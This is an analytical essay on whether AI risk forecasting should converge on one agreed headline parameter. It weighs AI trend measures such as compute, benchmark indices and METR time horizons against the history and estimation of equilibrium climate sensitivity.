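# Should AI risk forecasting converge on one agreed headline parameter?

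## What a headline parameter is, and the case for having one

AI risk forecasters try to estimate how quickly artificial intelligence will gain new abilities and how likely those abilities are to cause serious harm. A forecast here is a date, range or probability for something nobody has yet observed, given with a stated degree of confidence. Forecasters work at small research groups, universities, AI companies and international panels, and they publish in many units. Climate scientists also work with many quantities, but for decades they have given the most prominence to equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Whether AI forecasters should also settle on one number depends on what that number would need to do and whether AI has one that could do it.

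### What forecasters produce and who uses it

Most forecasts start from measured trends, including trends in the inputs to AI. The chief input is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations. For the models that use the most compute, the total has grown about fivefold a year. If that pace held until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute.

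Other trends track what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a standardised test used to compare models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Once the best models score near the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes between them, so forecasters also want scales that stay useful for longer than any single test. The report includes two such scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one score per model. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The time horizon, from the Berkeley nonprofit METR, is the length of task at which a fitted curve gives an AI a stated chance of success, usually 50%.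 Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to do the work.

Forecasters use trends to estimate dates and probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had reported a best score of 88% across the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty. The forecast was far off on a question whose answer can be checked, and most questions about AI risk are harder to check.

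Other forecasts concern acceleration, the possibility that AI will speed up AI research and so its own improvement. Some researchers explicitly model this loop, in which research effort makes software more efficient and better software adds to the research effort, while others ask people for estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills, gave 8%. Estimates can also vary widely within one organization. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that METR's researchers told its reporter the odds of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of this loop, starting in 2026 were anywhere from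 under 1% to about 10%.

The same article describes Wall Street investors, AI researchers and industry watchers studying METR's time-horizon chart closely, and chief executives making radical changes of strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. Governments are the other main audience. The United Nations panel presented its findings to them in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Both international reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early but may get firm evidence too late if they wait for it. To help with planning, the *International AI Safety Report* sets out four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in progress to systems as capable as human remote workers, and treats all four as plausible. A minister who asks how fast AI is moving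 therefore gets several trend lines, a few expert polls and four scenarios for 2030.

### The definition

A headline parameter is one agreed quantity that a field estimates jointly and uses to summarise its findings for decision-makers. The field has to agree on what the quantity is, but not on its value. Climate scientists, for example, broadly agreed on what climate sensitivity meant while arguing for decades over how large it is. Joint estimation means that separate groups, preferably using separate methods, estimate the same quantity, so a figure that only one organisation produces does not qualify, however famous it becomes. The parameter also has to reach decision-makers outside the field, so a number that only specialists use does not qualify either. Adopting a headline parameter would not require anyone to stop publishing other estimates.

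### Five kinds of number

Arguments about AI forecasts often conflate numbers used for different purposes. The differences are easier to see in climate science, which has a familiar example of each kind.

A system parameter describes how much a system responds to a stated push. Climate sensitivity, for example, is the eventual rise in global temperature from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It doesn't indicate how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and its value would be much the same if emissions stopped tomorrow.

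A state indicator measures a system's current state. The standard example is the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that the chemist Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. Maintaining it requires good instruments and patience, but no theory of how warming works.

A forecast date is when something is expected to cross a threshold, such as the year when average warming passes 1.5 °C. A forecaster estimates it from the climate's current state, its response to emissions, and a guess about future emissions. The date can therefore change because scientists have revised the physics or because countries have changed their plans, and readers cannot tell which from the date alone.

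A headline parameter can also be the probability of a bad outcome, such as the chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards, collapses this century. Or it can be a chosen target, such as the 2 °C limit on warming, which governments settled on in negotiations informed by science. Because a target is a decision rather than an estimate, it can be unwise but not incorrect.

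The AI numbers sort as follows.

| Kind of number | AI numbers of that kind | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| System parameter | Capability gained per doubling of compute; returns to software research (how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once) | Better evidence, or a change in how developers build AI |
| State indicator | Time horizon; Epoch Capabilities Index; compute used in the largest training run | Each new model |
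| Forecast date | Median timeline (the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI has reached a defined milestone); takeoff speed, as the interval between two milestones | Better evidence, and changes in investment or policy |
| Probability of a bad outcome | Probability of an AI catastrophe | All of the above, and judgements about safeguards |
| Chosen target | A compute threshold in a law; a developer's limit on acceptable risk | A decision |

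Readers of AI forecasts often mistake a state indicator for one of the other kinds. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the recent growth of time horizons, about tenfold a year, to reach a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do most of what a skilled human can). Getting from the indicator to a date requires at least two more assumptions, about how long a task must be before success at it counts as general intelligence and about how long the growth will last. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

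The slope of a trend can also be mistaken for a system parameter. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than the current point on it. This is good advice for noticing a change of pace, but the slope is not a system parameter. It measures the capability gained per month, and in most months developers have also been buying more compute and hiring more researchers. If that growth in investment stopped, the slope would probably flatten even if an extra unit of compute still added as much capability as before. Similarly, warming per decade depends on both how sensitive the climate is and how much people emitted.

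The distinction matters for choosing a headline parameter because governments that disagree about future investment could all use the same system parameter, each combining it with its own assumptions, as they can with climate sensitivity. A forecast date already includes one set of assumptions. State indicators have the advantage that they can be measured directly.

### The argument for convergence

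The case for agreeing on one number rests on five premises.

1. A shared number improves research and decisions.
2. AI has a quantity that is well defined and stable enough to serve.
3. Independent lines of evidence can estimate it.
4. Knowing it settles much of what decisions depend on.
5. The gains exceed what the field loses by compressing its findings into one number.

These can fail separately. If AI has no suitable quantity, the field has nothing to converge on. *There is no IQ for AI* argues that people debate takeoff speed as though models had a general power level, and that the resulting disputes are hard to turn into anything measurable. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise described capabilities in early 2026 as "jagged", with systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Epoch AI's success in placing dozens of benchmarks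 on one scale is some evidence that a suitable quantity exists, but it is limited because anyone can average a set of scores, and the difficulty is knowing how much the average leaves out.

The premise about independent evidence requires more than several charts that point the same way. Two trend lines based on the same models and overlapping tests share mistakes, so agreement between them would add little confidence.

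How much a single number can settle is open to dispute, even in the climate case. Dean Rovang, in *Climate Sensitivity*, argues that almost nothing people ought to do would change if the figure turned out to be three degrees per doubling of CO2 instead of four. Sanderson, in *Relating Climate Sensitivity Indices to projection uncertainty*, asks whether any single number can summarise the uncertainty in the global response to greenhouse gases, and compares several candidate measures with the future warming that climate models project. If Rovang is right, premise 4 is weaker but premise 1 is unaffected, because a number can give researchers a common problem and a way to compare their results even if it makes little difference to what a government should do.

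The last premise concerns the drawbacks of a single number. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco say the demand for single scores is strong because regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers want indicators they can interpret, and the public wants clear verdicts. They object that one score hides trade-offs, since a model may become safer while its decisions become less transparent, and they propose several measures that constrain one another. The objection is strongest against composite scores, which add unlike things together. It is weaker against a system parameter such as climate sensitivity, which is a single quantity, though such a parameter may leave a great deal out.

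### Steinhardt's case for public measurement

In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (February 2026), Jacob Steinhardt directly defends the premise that shared numbers improve decisions. Steinhardt, whose organisation Transluce builds tools for evaluating AI, defines governance as the constraints, incentives and oversight that shape how companies develop AI. He advises technically skilled people who want to improve governance to build technology that changes those conditions. He finds two mechanisms, better measurement and falling costs, at work across climate policy, food safety and the response to COVID-19.

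On this account, measurement helps in three ways. It guides strategy, as the Keeling curve and global temperature records did for climate policy and testing did in the pandemic. It also changes incentives. Once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular operators, operators began repairing major leaks within days of detection. Finally, it makes rules enforceable. American fuel-economy standards became possible because regulators had the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance and so gives repeatable results. Cap-and-trade schemes, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, also needed continuous measurement of industrial emissions.

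Steinhardt then considers what fills the same roles in AI. For orienting strategy, he names METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's reports on training compute, which regulators can use to estimate how soon models will cross a given threshold. The other roles are largely unfilled. He sees no good public metrics for faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and he describes compute accounting methods as still at an early stage. He argues that without reproducible evaluations, developers largely define how their own systems are measured, and legal requirements to test are hard to enforce.

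The examples make a good case that measurement can help governance, but a weaker one for a single number. Dynamometers, methane satellites and the genetic sequencing of food-borne bacteria are separate instruments, each suited to a particular rule or kind of offender. The climate records that Steinhardt credits with orienting strategy are state indicators, and climate sensitivity is not among his examples. Measurement was also not the main cause of emissions cuts. Steinhardt gives probably the largest share of the credit to cheap wind and solar power, and global emissions kept rising for decades after Keeling began his record.

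He also admits that the comparison with climate has limits. Carbon dioxide was "a natural target", he writes, because scientists had established the causal chain from emissions to warming; for AI "the answer is less obvious". The corresponding chain, from compute to capability to harm, is much less well established. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world performance, so that even perfectly predictable scores would leave the effects on society highly uncertain. AI is also harder to measure because developers respond to the measurement, as carbon dioxide does not, and Gasser and colleagues argue that the models themselves can learn to perform for the test.

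## What equilibrium climate sensitivity measures and how it is estimated

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. In reality, carbon dioxide rises gradually, along with other gases and with particles that reflect sunlight, and the climate has no time to settle. Scientists therefore have to infer ECS from physics, thermometer and satellite records, and climates of the distant past. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C, meaning that the chance of the true value falling in that range is at least about two in three.

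### What the definition includes

A warmer world has moister air, less snow, different clouds and different forests, and each of these changes affects how much more the world warms. A definition of ECS has to specify which of them count. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo et al., 2021), a chapter of the IPCC report, includes all of them but leaves out the long-term response of the ice sheets, which can take several thousand years. It also fixes the carbon dioxide concentration at double its starting level, so any extra carbon that warming soils release does not affect the value.

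These boundaries are partly a convention, and the IPCC has moved them. Earlier assessments counted a short list of physical processes that goes back to a 1979 report led by Jule Charney: water vapour, the change of temperature with height, surface reflectivity and clouds. Forster and colleagues added others, such as shifts in vegetation and in natural airborne particles. The additions nearly cancel out, so they changed the uncertainty but not the central estimate. Letting the ice sheets respond too gives a different quantity, Earth system sensitivity, which is probably larger because shrinking ice sheets reflect less sunlight. Either choice is legitimate, but researchers have to convert their figures to a common definition before comparing them.

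### Forcing divided by feedback

In a stable climate, Earth sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun. Extra carbon dioxide traps some of the outgoing heat. The resulting imbalance, before the surface has warmed, is called the forcing, and Forster and colleagues put it at 3.93 watts per square metre for a doubling. Warming then restores the balance, because a hotter planet radiates more. The net feedback parameter, α, is the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. Their estimate from the individual physical processes is −1.16 watts per square metre per °C, where the minus sign means that warming shrinks the imbalance. If ΔN is the imbalance, ΔF the forcing and ΔT the warming, then

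ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

At equilibrium ΔN is zero, so

ECS = −ΔF/α = 3.93/1.16 ≈ 3.4 °C

An equivalent formula makes the role of feedbacks easier to see. If nothing but temperature changed, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C, written ΔT₀. But that warming adds water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and alters snow and clouds. Together these responses add a fraction f of the original warming. The added warming triggers a further fraction f of itself, and so on. For f between 0 and 1, the series ΔT₀(1 + f + f² + …) sums to

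ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f)

The IPCC's process-based values correspond to an f of about 0.65. Without feedbacks, each degree of warming would send roughly 3.3 extra watts per square metre to space. Feedbacks cancel about 2.1 of those watts, leaving 1.16. Water vapour and the change of temperature with height together contribute the most. Clouds contribute less, an estimated 0.42 watts per square metre per °C, but they are the largest source of uncertainty, with a 90% range of −0.10 to 0.94.

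### Why the upper tail is long

| Feedback fraction, f | Warming from a doubling, if ΔT₀ = 1.2 °C |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 6.0 °C |

Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last. If the best estimate of f is 0.6, a true value 0.2 lower would put ECS 1 °C below its estimate, while a true value 0.2 higher would put it 3 °C above. In 2007 Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed that symmetric uncertainty about f therefore produces skewed uncertainty about ECS, with a long tail of high values. They also argued that better knowledge of the individual feedbacks would not shorten the tail much.

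For their process-based estimate, Forster and colleagues assume a bell curve for α, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and another for the forcing. The resulting 90% range for ECS is 2.1 to 7.7 °C, which extends 1.3 °C below the median of 3.4 °C and 4.3 °C above it. Uncertainty about α contributes about three times as much to that range as uncertainty about the forcing.

One objection is that the bell curve is an assumption. Adding up several separately estimated feedbacks gives some reason to expect one, but a bell curve extends indefinitely. With the IPCC's figures, it gives α about a 1 in 500 chance of being zero or positive, in which case the planet would never reach a new balance. The far end of the tail therefore partly reflects the choice of curve. The range also depends on the assumption that errors in the forcing and in α are unrelated. In climate models the two tend to offset each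 other, and allowing for this would narrow the range by 14%, but Forster and colleagues were not confident enough in the physical explanation to rely on it.

Better knowledge of feedbacks would also help more than Roe and Baker's argument suggests. Setting aside uncertainty in the forcing, the IPCC's process-based figures imply about a 24% chance that ECS exceeds 4.5 °C. Halving the standard deviation of α while keeping its central value the same would reduce that chance to about 8%. Most importantly, the argument applies only to estimates made by adding up feedbacks. Other kinds of evidence can rule out high values without measuring f.

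### Warming since 1850

One alternative is to apply the energy equation to the warming that has already happened. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the planet warmed by about 1.03 °C, while the forcing rose by 2.20 watts per square metre and the imbalance by 0.59. Warming had therefore offset the other 1.61 watts. Scaling up to the forcing from a doubling gives

3.93 × 1.03/1.61 ≈ 2.5 °C

Forster and colleagues give this figure a 90% range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C. The estimate depends on feedbacks staying as they have been, which they probably will not. So far the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern part. Warm air from the west spreads at altitude over the cooler eastern waters and encourages low clouds there, which reflect sunlight. Climate models and evidence from past climates suggest that the east will eventually catch up. The clouds would then thin, and each further degree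 of warming would do less to restore the planet's energy balance. Climate scientists call this dependence on where warming occurs the pattern effect.

Estimates of ECS from the historical record can be far too low. In one climate model, the historical method gives 1.8 °C, although the model's actual ECS is about 5 °C. Forster and colleagues tried two corrections for the real planet. A small one, from models that simulate both the ocean and the atmosphere, raises the estimate to 2.7 °C (90% range 1.7 to 5.9 °C). A larger one, based on observed sea temperatures, raises it to 3.5 °C (range 1.7 to 13.8 °C). The corrections barely change the lower limit but make the upper limit almost useless, so the historical record is mainly good for ruling out low values.

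Changing feedbacks also affect how modellers calculate ECS. Running a full climate model to equilibrium takes thousands of simulated years, so they usually raise carbon dioxide abruptly, simulate about 150 years, and extrapolate to the point where the energy imbalance would vanish. Rugenstein, Bloch-Johnson and colleagues (2020) checked this shortcut against 27 very long simulations from 15 models in *Equilibrium climate sensitivity estimated by equilibrating climate models*. The median equilibrium warming was 17% higher than the first 150 years implied, which would raise an estimate of 3 °C to about 3.5 °C.

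The simple formula treats α as a constant, which these results show is only an approximation. The feedbacks depend on where the warming occurs and how long it has lasted, and Forster and colleagues expect them to amplify warming more in a hotter climate. A single ECS value is still a useful summary, but two careful studies can disagree because they measured the response over different periods or from different starting temperatures.

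### Past climates

Past climates avoid some of these problems because they had thousands of years to settle, and their changes in forcing were often as large as a doubling of carbon dioxide. At the coldest point of the last ice age, roughly 20,000 years ago, the planet was about 5 to 7 °C cooler than before industrialisation. Scientists estimate past temperatures from chemical and biological traces, and greenhouse gas levels from air trapped in ice cores. They count the ice sheets as part of the forcing because ECS leaves out the ice sheets' response. They then estimate ECS by dividing the temperature change by the total forcing and multiplying by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

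The opposite case is the mid-Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 425 parts per million and the continents lay roughly where they do now. Scientists are less certain about carbon dioxide levels the further back they look, but errors in the Pliocene evidence have largely different causes from errors in the ice-age evidence. Forster and colleagues average studies of the last ice age with studies of older warm periods and get an ECS of about 3.4 °C. From past climates alone, they consider ECS likely to be below 4.5 °C.

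### Combining the evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, combined evidence from process physics, the historical record and past climates in one calculation. Its Bayesian method starts from a spread of possible ECS values and reweights each one by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose an ECS of 6 °C fits the ice-age evidence a quarter as well as 3 °C does, and fits the process evidence half as well. If the two kinds of evidence have independent errors, 6 °C fits the combined evidence only an eighth as well. Moderate evidence from several sources can therefore make extreme values improbable even when no single source could.

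Sherwood and colleagues found that sensitivities below 2 °C were hard to reconcile with any of their three kinds of evidence, and that ice-age cooling was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives the Sherwood study's range as 2.3 to 4.5 °C, with a best estimate near 3 °C.

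The IPCC drew on this work but reached its own judgement. It also considered emergent constraints. In this method, researchers look for something observable, such as recent warming, that varies with ECS across many climate models, then use the real-world observation to identify the more plausible models. Forster and colleagues made the following assessments.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Likely (at least 66%) | Very likely (at least 90%) |
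|---|---|---|---|
| Process physics | 3.4 °C | 2.5 to 5.1 °C | 2.1 to 7.7 °C |
| Warming since 1850 | 2.5 to 3.5 °C | above 2.2 °C | above 1.8 °C |
| Past climates | 3.3 to 3.4 °C | below 4.5 °C | above 1.5 °C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3 °C | not given | 1.5 to 5.0 °C |
| Combined | 3 °C | 2.5 to 4.0 °C | 2.0 to 5.0 °C |

The combined best estimate is below the 3.4 °C obtained by dividing forcing by feedback. That calculation uses only the process evidence, while recent warming and the emergent constraints allow or favour lower values. An ECS of 3 °C corresponds to an α of about −1.3 instead of −1.16, which is well within the uncertainty in α. The combined range has a much lower upper end than the process range. The IPCC's previous assessment, which did not formally combine the evidence, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

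The methods are not completely independent. Researchers use climate models to help estimate cloud feedbacks, past forcing and the pattern effect, so an error common to the models could affect several lines of the table. Forster and colleagues kept the uncertainty on emergent constraints wide because many of those studies reuse the same models. Earlier IPCC reports used the models' own ECS values as direct evidence, but Forster and colleagues did not. Some of the newest models had values above 5 °C.

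### Transient response and warming per tonne of carbon

People alive today will not see the climate reach equilibrium, so scientists also use the transient climate response (TCR). This is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. TCR is lower than ECS because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. The IPCC's best estimate of TCR is 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C and a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

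A simple approximation adds the ocean's effect, κ, to the bottom of the fraction:

TCR ≈ ΔF/(−α + κ)

With Forster and colleagues' value of 0.84 for κ, this gives 3.93/(1.16 + 0.84), or about 2.0 °C, which matches their process-based estimate. Adding κ moves the denominator further from zero, which makes TCR less sensitive than ECS to errors in the feedbacks and shortens the tail of its distribution. If α is one standard deviation stronger or weaker than the central estimate, ECS ranges from 2.5 to 5.2 °C but TCR only from 1.6 to 2.5 °C.

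A third measure, the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, is the warming per tonne of carbon emitted. Unlike the other two, it takes account of how much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air. The IPCC's 2021 report puts it at about 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. Governments can use it to calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit before passing a given temperature.

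TCR is a better guide than ECS to warming over the next few decades, because it describes a climate that is still adjusting, as the real one is, and because observed warming constrains it more tightly. Warming per tonne is the most direct measure for setting a limit on total emissions. ECS is still informative, especially about the longer term, and both ECS and TCR help explain why some climate models project more warming this century than others. Forster and colleagues find that, under moderate to high emissions, uncertainty about these two quantities is the main source of uncertainty in projected temperatures. If emissions fall to net zero, uncertainty about aerosols (airborne particles, many of them from pollution) and other short-lived influences also matters considerably.

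Staying below 2 °C of warming requires deep emissions cuts whether ECS is high or low. That supports part of Rovang's argument that the exact figure changes little about what people should do. The figure still matters, because the same emissions would cause more warming if ECS were high.

### Where scientists still disagree

Much of the dispute comes from uncertainty about how much of the warming from greenhouse gases aerosols have offset. High sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling can produce the same historical temperatures as low sensitivity with weak cooling. Boardman and colleagues cite a low and a high recent estimate. Skeie and colleagues (2024) infer an ECS of about 2.2 °C after allowing for the pattern effect, while James Hansen and colleagues (2025) argue for 4.5 °C on the grounds that Earth has been reflecting less sunlight, partly as a feedback from warming.

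Satellite data count against the low values. Since 2001, the CERES instruments have measured the sunlight that Earth reflects and the heat it emits. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a team led by Gunnar Myhre of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO compared these measurements with 37 climate models. According to the team, models with an ECS below 2.9 °C show too small a rise in absorbed sunlight. Models below 2.5 °C cannot match the record even if they underestimate the effect of falling aerosol pollution.

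In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) looked at the average energy imbalance from 2001 to 2025 instead of trends in its components. Across 30 models, they found that higher ECS generally goes with a larger imbalance, and that models with an ECS of 3 to 5 °C fit the observations best. Most of the models underestimate how fast the imbalance has grown, but the researchers doubt that this is because the models' sensitivity is too low. The simulated imbalance is above the observed one early in the period and below it later, which they think points to natural variability or errors in the models' forcing.

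The disagreement over TCR is more direct. Boardman and colleagues compared observed warming since 1975 with 31 models and estimated a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Adding data from 2020 to 2024 raised the central estimate only slightly, and they conclude that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 does not justify a higher range. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, which starts just above Boardman and colleagues' best estimate.

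Gyuleva and colleagues found that temperature trends from 1981 to 2024 implied a TCR of 1.2 to 2.2 °C, while satellite trends from 2001 to 2024 implied 1.8 to 3.0 °C, and no model matched both. They then used a statistical method to remove natural variability, which they believe had made earlier temperature-based estimates too low. The two kinds of evidence became compatible only when they also used the same period, 2001 to 2024, for both.

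Which estimate is better depends largely on what happened in the Pacific. If an unusual pattern of sea temperatures held back warming for several decades, Boardman and colleagues' figure is too low, and they acknowledge this uncertainty. If the recent satellite trend partly reflects a temporary swing, as Bimpiri and colleagues suspect, Gyuleva and colleagues' range may be too high. The studies based on CERES share one satellite record and many of the same models, so they are not three independent confirmations. An ECS below about 2.5 °C looks less plausible than it did in 2021, but the case for a value well above 3 °C is weaker. Even the lowest and highest values in this debate, 2.2 and 4.5 °C, fall within the IPCC's 90% range.

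### Why ECS can be estimated at all

Scientists can argue productively about ECS partly because it is defined as the response to a specific change, a doubling of carbon dioxide. Physicists can calculate much of the resulting forcing from how the gas absorbs radiation at each wavelength. ECS is also measured in a physical unit, degrees Celsius, so a geologist studying ice-age sediments and a team analysing satellite data can tell whether their estimates agree, once they have allowed for differences in definition.

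Scientists cannot rerun Earth's history under controlled conditions, but ice and sediments preserve evidence of large natural changes in carbon dioxide and of the temperatures that went with them. This evidence is relevant to today's climate because the same physics applies, although scientists have to correct for different ice sheets and starting temperatures.

Those laws also do not change when people learn the value of ECS. If the IPCC announced tomorrow that ECS was 4 °C, governments might cut emissions faster, but the cuts would not change ECS.

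## How climate sensitivity came to organise research and policy

Equilibrium climate sensitivity became climate science's headline parameter without anyone planning it. It began as a routine test that modellers ran on their own models, and by 1995 the chair of the IPCC was presenting it to governments. Its history is a test of the first premise of the argument for convergence, that a shared number improves research and decisions.

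### From a model test to a published range

Climate models differ in so many details that they are hard to compare directly. It is easier to compare how much each one warms in response to the same change, and modellers settled on a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Boundary Objects*, Bård Lahn's review of research on how climate science and policy interact, describes this measure, climate sensitivity, as originally a tool for comparing models.

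The test acquired its range in 1979. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent check on predictions of warming, and the academy convened nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, examined how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide rose by a given amount. The group did not consider itself competent to predict human society, so it left out how much fuel people would burn, which made its answer a parameter of the climate system instead of a forecast.

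Charney's group had only five simulations, from two teams, and only one had been published. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's team at a US government laboratory in Princeton and implied warming of about 2 to 3 °C for a doubling of CO2. The other two came from James Hansen's team at NASA and gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C. The group judged that Manabe's models probably understated the feedbacks from snow, ice and water vapour and that Hansen's probably overstated them. It therefore took 2 °C as a lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two simulations, as an upper bound.

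Charney and colleagues then added margins for error of 0.5 °C at the bottom, because they had found no sign of a strong feedback that would reduce warming, and 1 °C at the top, because the effects of high clouds were uncertain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. They called the model-based bounds "at best informed guesses". Elsewhere they described the ±1.5 °C as a "probable error", which in statistics usually means a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, but their calculation yields no such probability. A separate estimate from simpler models gave nearly the same range, 1.6 to 4.5 °C, but a lower likely value of 2.4 °C.

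A second academy panel reviewed the same question in 1982, partly because some recent papers had argued for a lower sensitivity. In the National Academies' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the panel explained that it used a doubling of carbon dioxide as "a convenient benchmark" because so many existing studies had done so. No important threshold lay between the carbon dioxide level of the time and a doubling, so the choice was arbitrary, but it made new results comparable with old ones. Each study that used a doubling gave later researchers another reason to use it too.

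### The range reaches governments

The IPCC, founded in 1988, kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its first three reports, but used it to inform governments rather than to compare models. Governments wanted to know how much warming to expect if emissions continued, and climate sensitivity became a shorthand answer.

The countries that had signed the United Nations climate convention held their first conference in 1995, in Berlin. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC and had been one of the nine scientists at Woods Hole, delivered the IPCC's statement. Lahn reports that the climate sensitivity range was among its main messages. The range had started as two teams' model results with margins for error, and was now presented as a statement about the planet.

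According to Lahn, using climate sensitivity in policy also changed the research. Modellers can learn a good deal from comparing models without knowing which is right, but a government that relies on the number needs the true value, or at least tighter limits on it. Policy therefore created a demand to measure sensitivity as a real property of the Earth, which made the concept more important to scientists than it had been as a test for comparing models.

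### The anchoring argument

In 1998 van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley published the classic study of this history, *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*. They compared successive international assessments and found that the estimated range for climate sensitivity had stayed the same over two decades, even though knowledge of the climate and methods of analysing it had changed dramatically. They concluded that scientists had kept the numbers while continually adapting their meaning to new ideas. They called the range an anchoring device, an agreed estimate that keeps its value while the reasoning behind it changes, and so holds science and policy together.

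The IPCC could keep the same range while changing how it was derived, the best estimate within it and the probability attached to it. By the time of its first report, in 1990, the available models gave values from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the IPCC decided that this did not justify changing the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The same report lowered the best estimate from 3 to 2.5 °C. Charney's group had not calculated a probability for the range, but by 2013 the IPCC gave it at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

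Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought this vagueness was useful. A modeller could read the range as the spread of credible models, an economist could use it as an input to a cost estimate, and a negotiator could take it as proof that the problem was serious. The article describes an "implicit social contract" under which each group tolerated the others' readings without having to accept them. If the IPCC had revised the numbers every few years, all the groups would have had to revisit the arguments based on them.

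This account of how the range worked is persuasive, but its explanation of why the range stayed the same competes with a simpler one, that the new evidence gave no clear reason to move either end. The two explanations are hard to separate because a panel that judges evidence "not enough to justify a change" may be responding to the evidence or to its own attachment to the old figure. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) argues that this attachment is a general weakness of panels that seek agreement, which tend to start from the position they agreed last time.

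Anchoring also has a psychological meaning, which van der Sluijs and colleagues did not intend in their 1998 article. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, warn that the IPCC's numerical estimates become "anchored" in the minds of policymakers, who then pay too little attention to extreme outcomes. On that view the number's persistence is mainly a danger, whereas van der Sluijs and colleagues thought it also allowed people with different interests to work together.

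### The missing best estimate of 2013

The IPCC eventually raised the lower end of the range to 2 °C in 2007 and gave a most likely value of about 3 °C. In 2013 it returned the lower end to 1.5 °C and declined to give a best estimate, citing in a footnote "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence".

The disagreement came mainly from studies of recent warming and the planet's energy balance. The surface had warmed slowly since the late 1990s, and these studies implied lower sensitivities than climate models and evidence from past climates did. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, described one study that used temperatures up to 2011 and found a most likely value of 2.5 °C. Leaving out the data after 2001 raised that value to 2.8 °C. Sensitivity should be nearly constant, so an estimate that changes this much with a decade of data probably also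 reflects natural variability.

Scientists were already arguing in public about how much weight to give such results. *Sensitivity about sensitivity* (Curry, 2013) collected the exchange several months before the IPCC published. Reto Knutti, a climate scientist commenting on a new Norwegian study that had found a low value, said that the observations constrained sensitivity only weakly, so each result depended heavily on the researchers' assumptions. James Annan, a climate scientist and frequent critic of Curry's views, answered that the published studies contradicted this. He thought that values above 4 °C had become hard to reconcile with the observations, and accused the IPCC of relying on an interview study of 14 experts instead of published data analyses.

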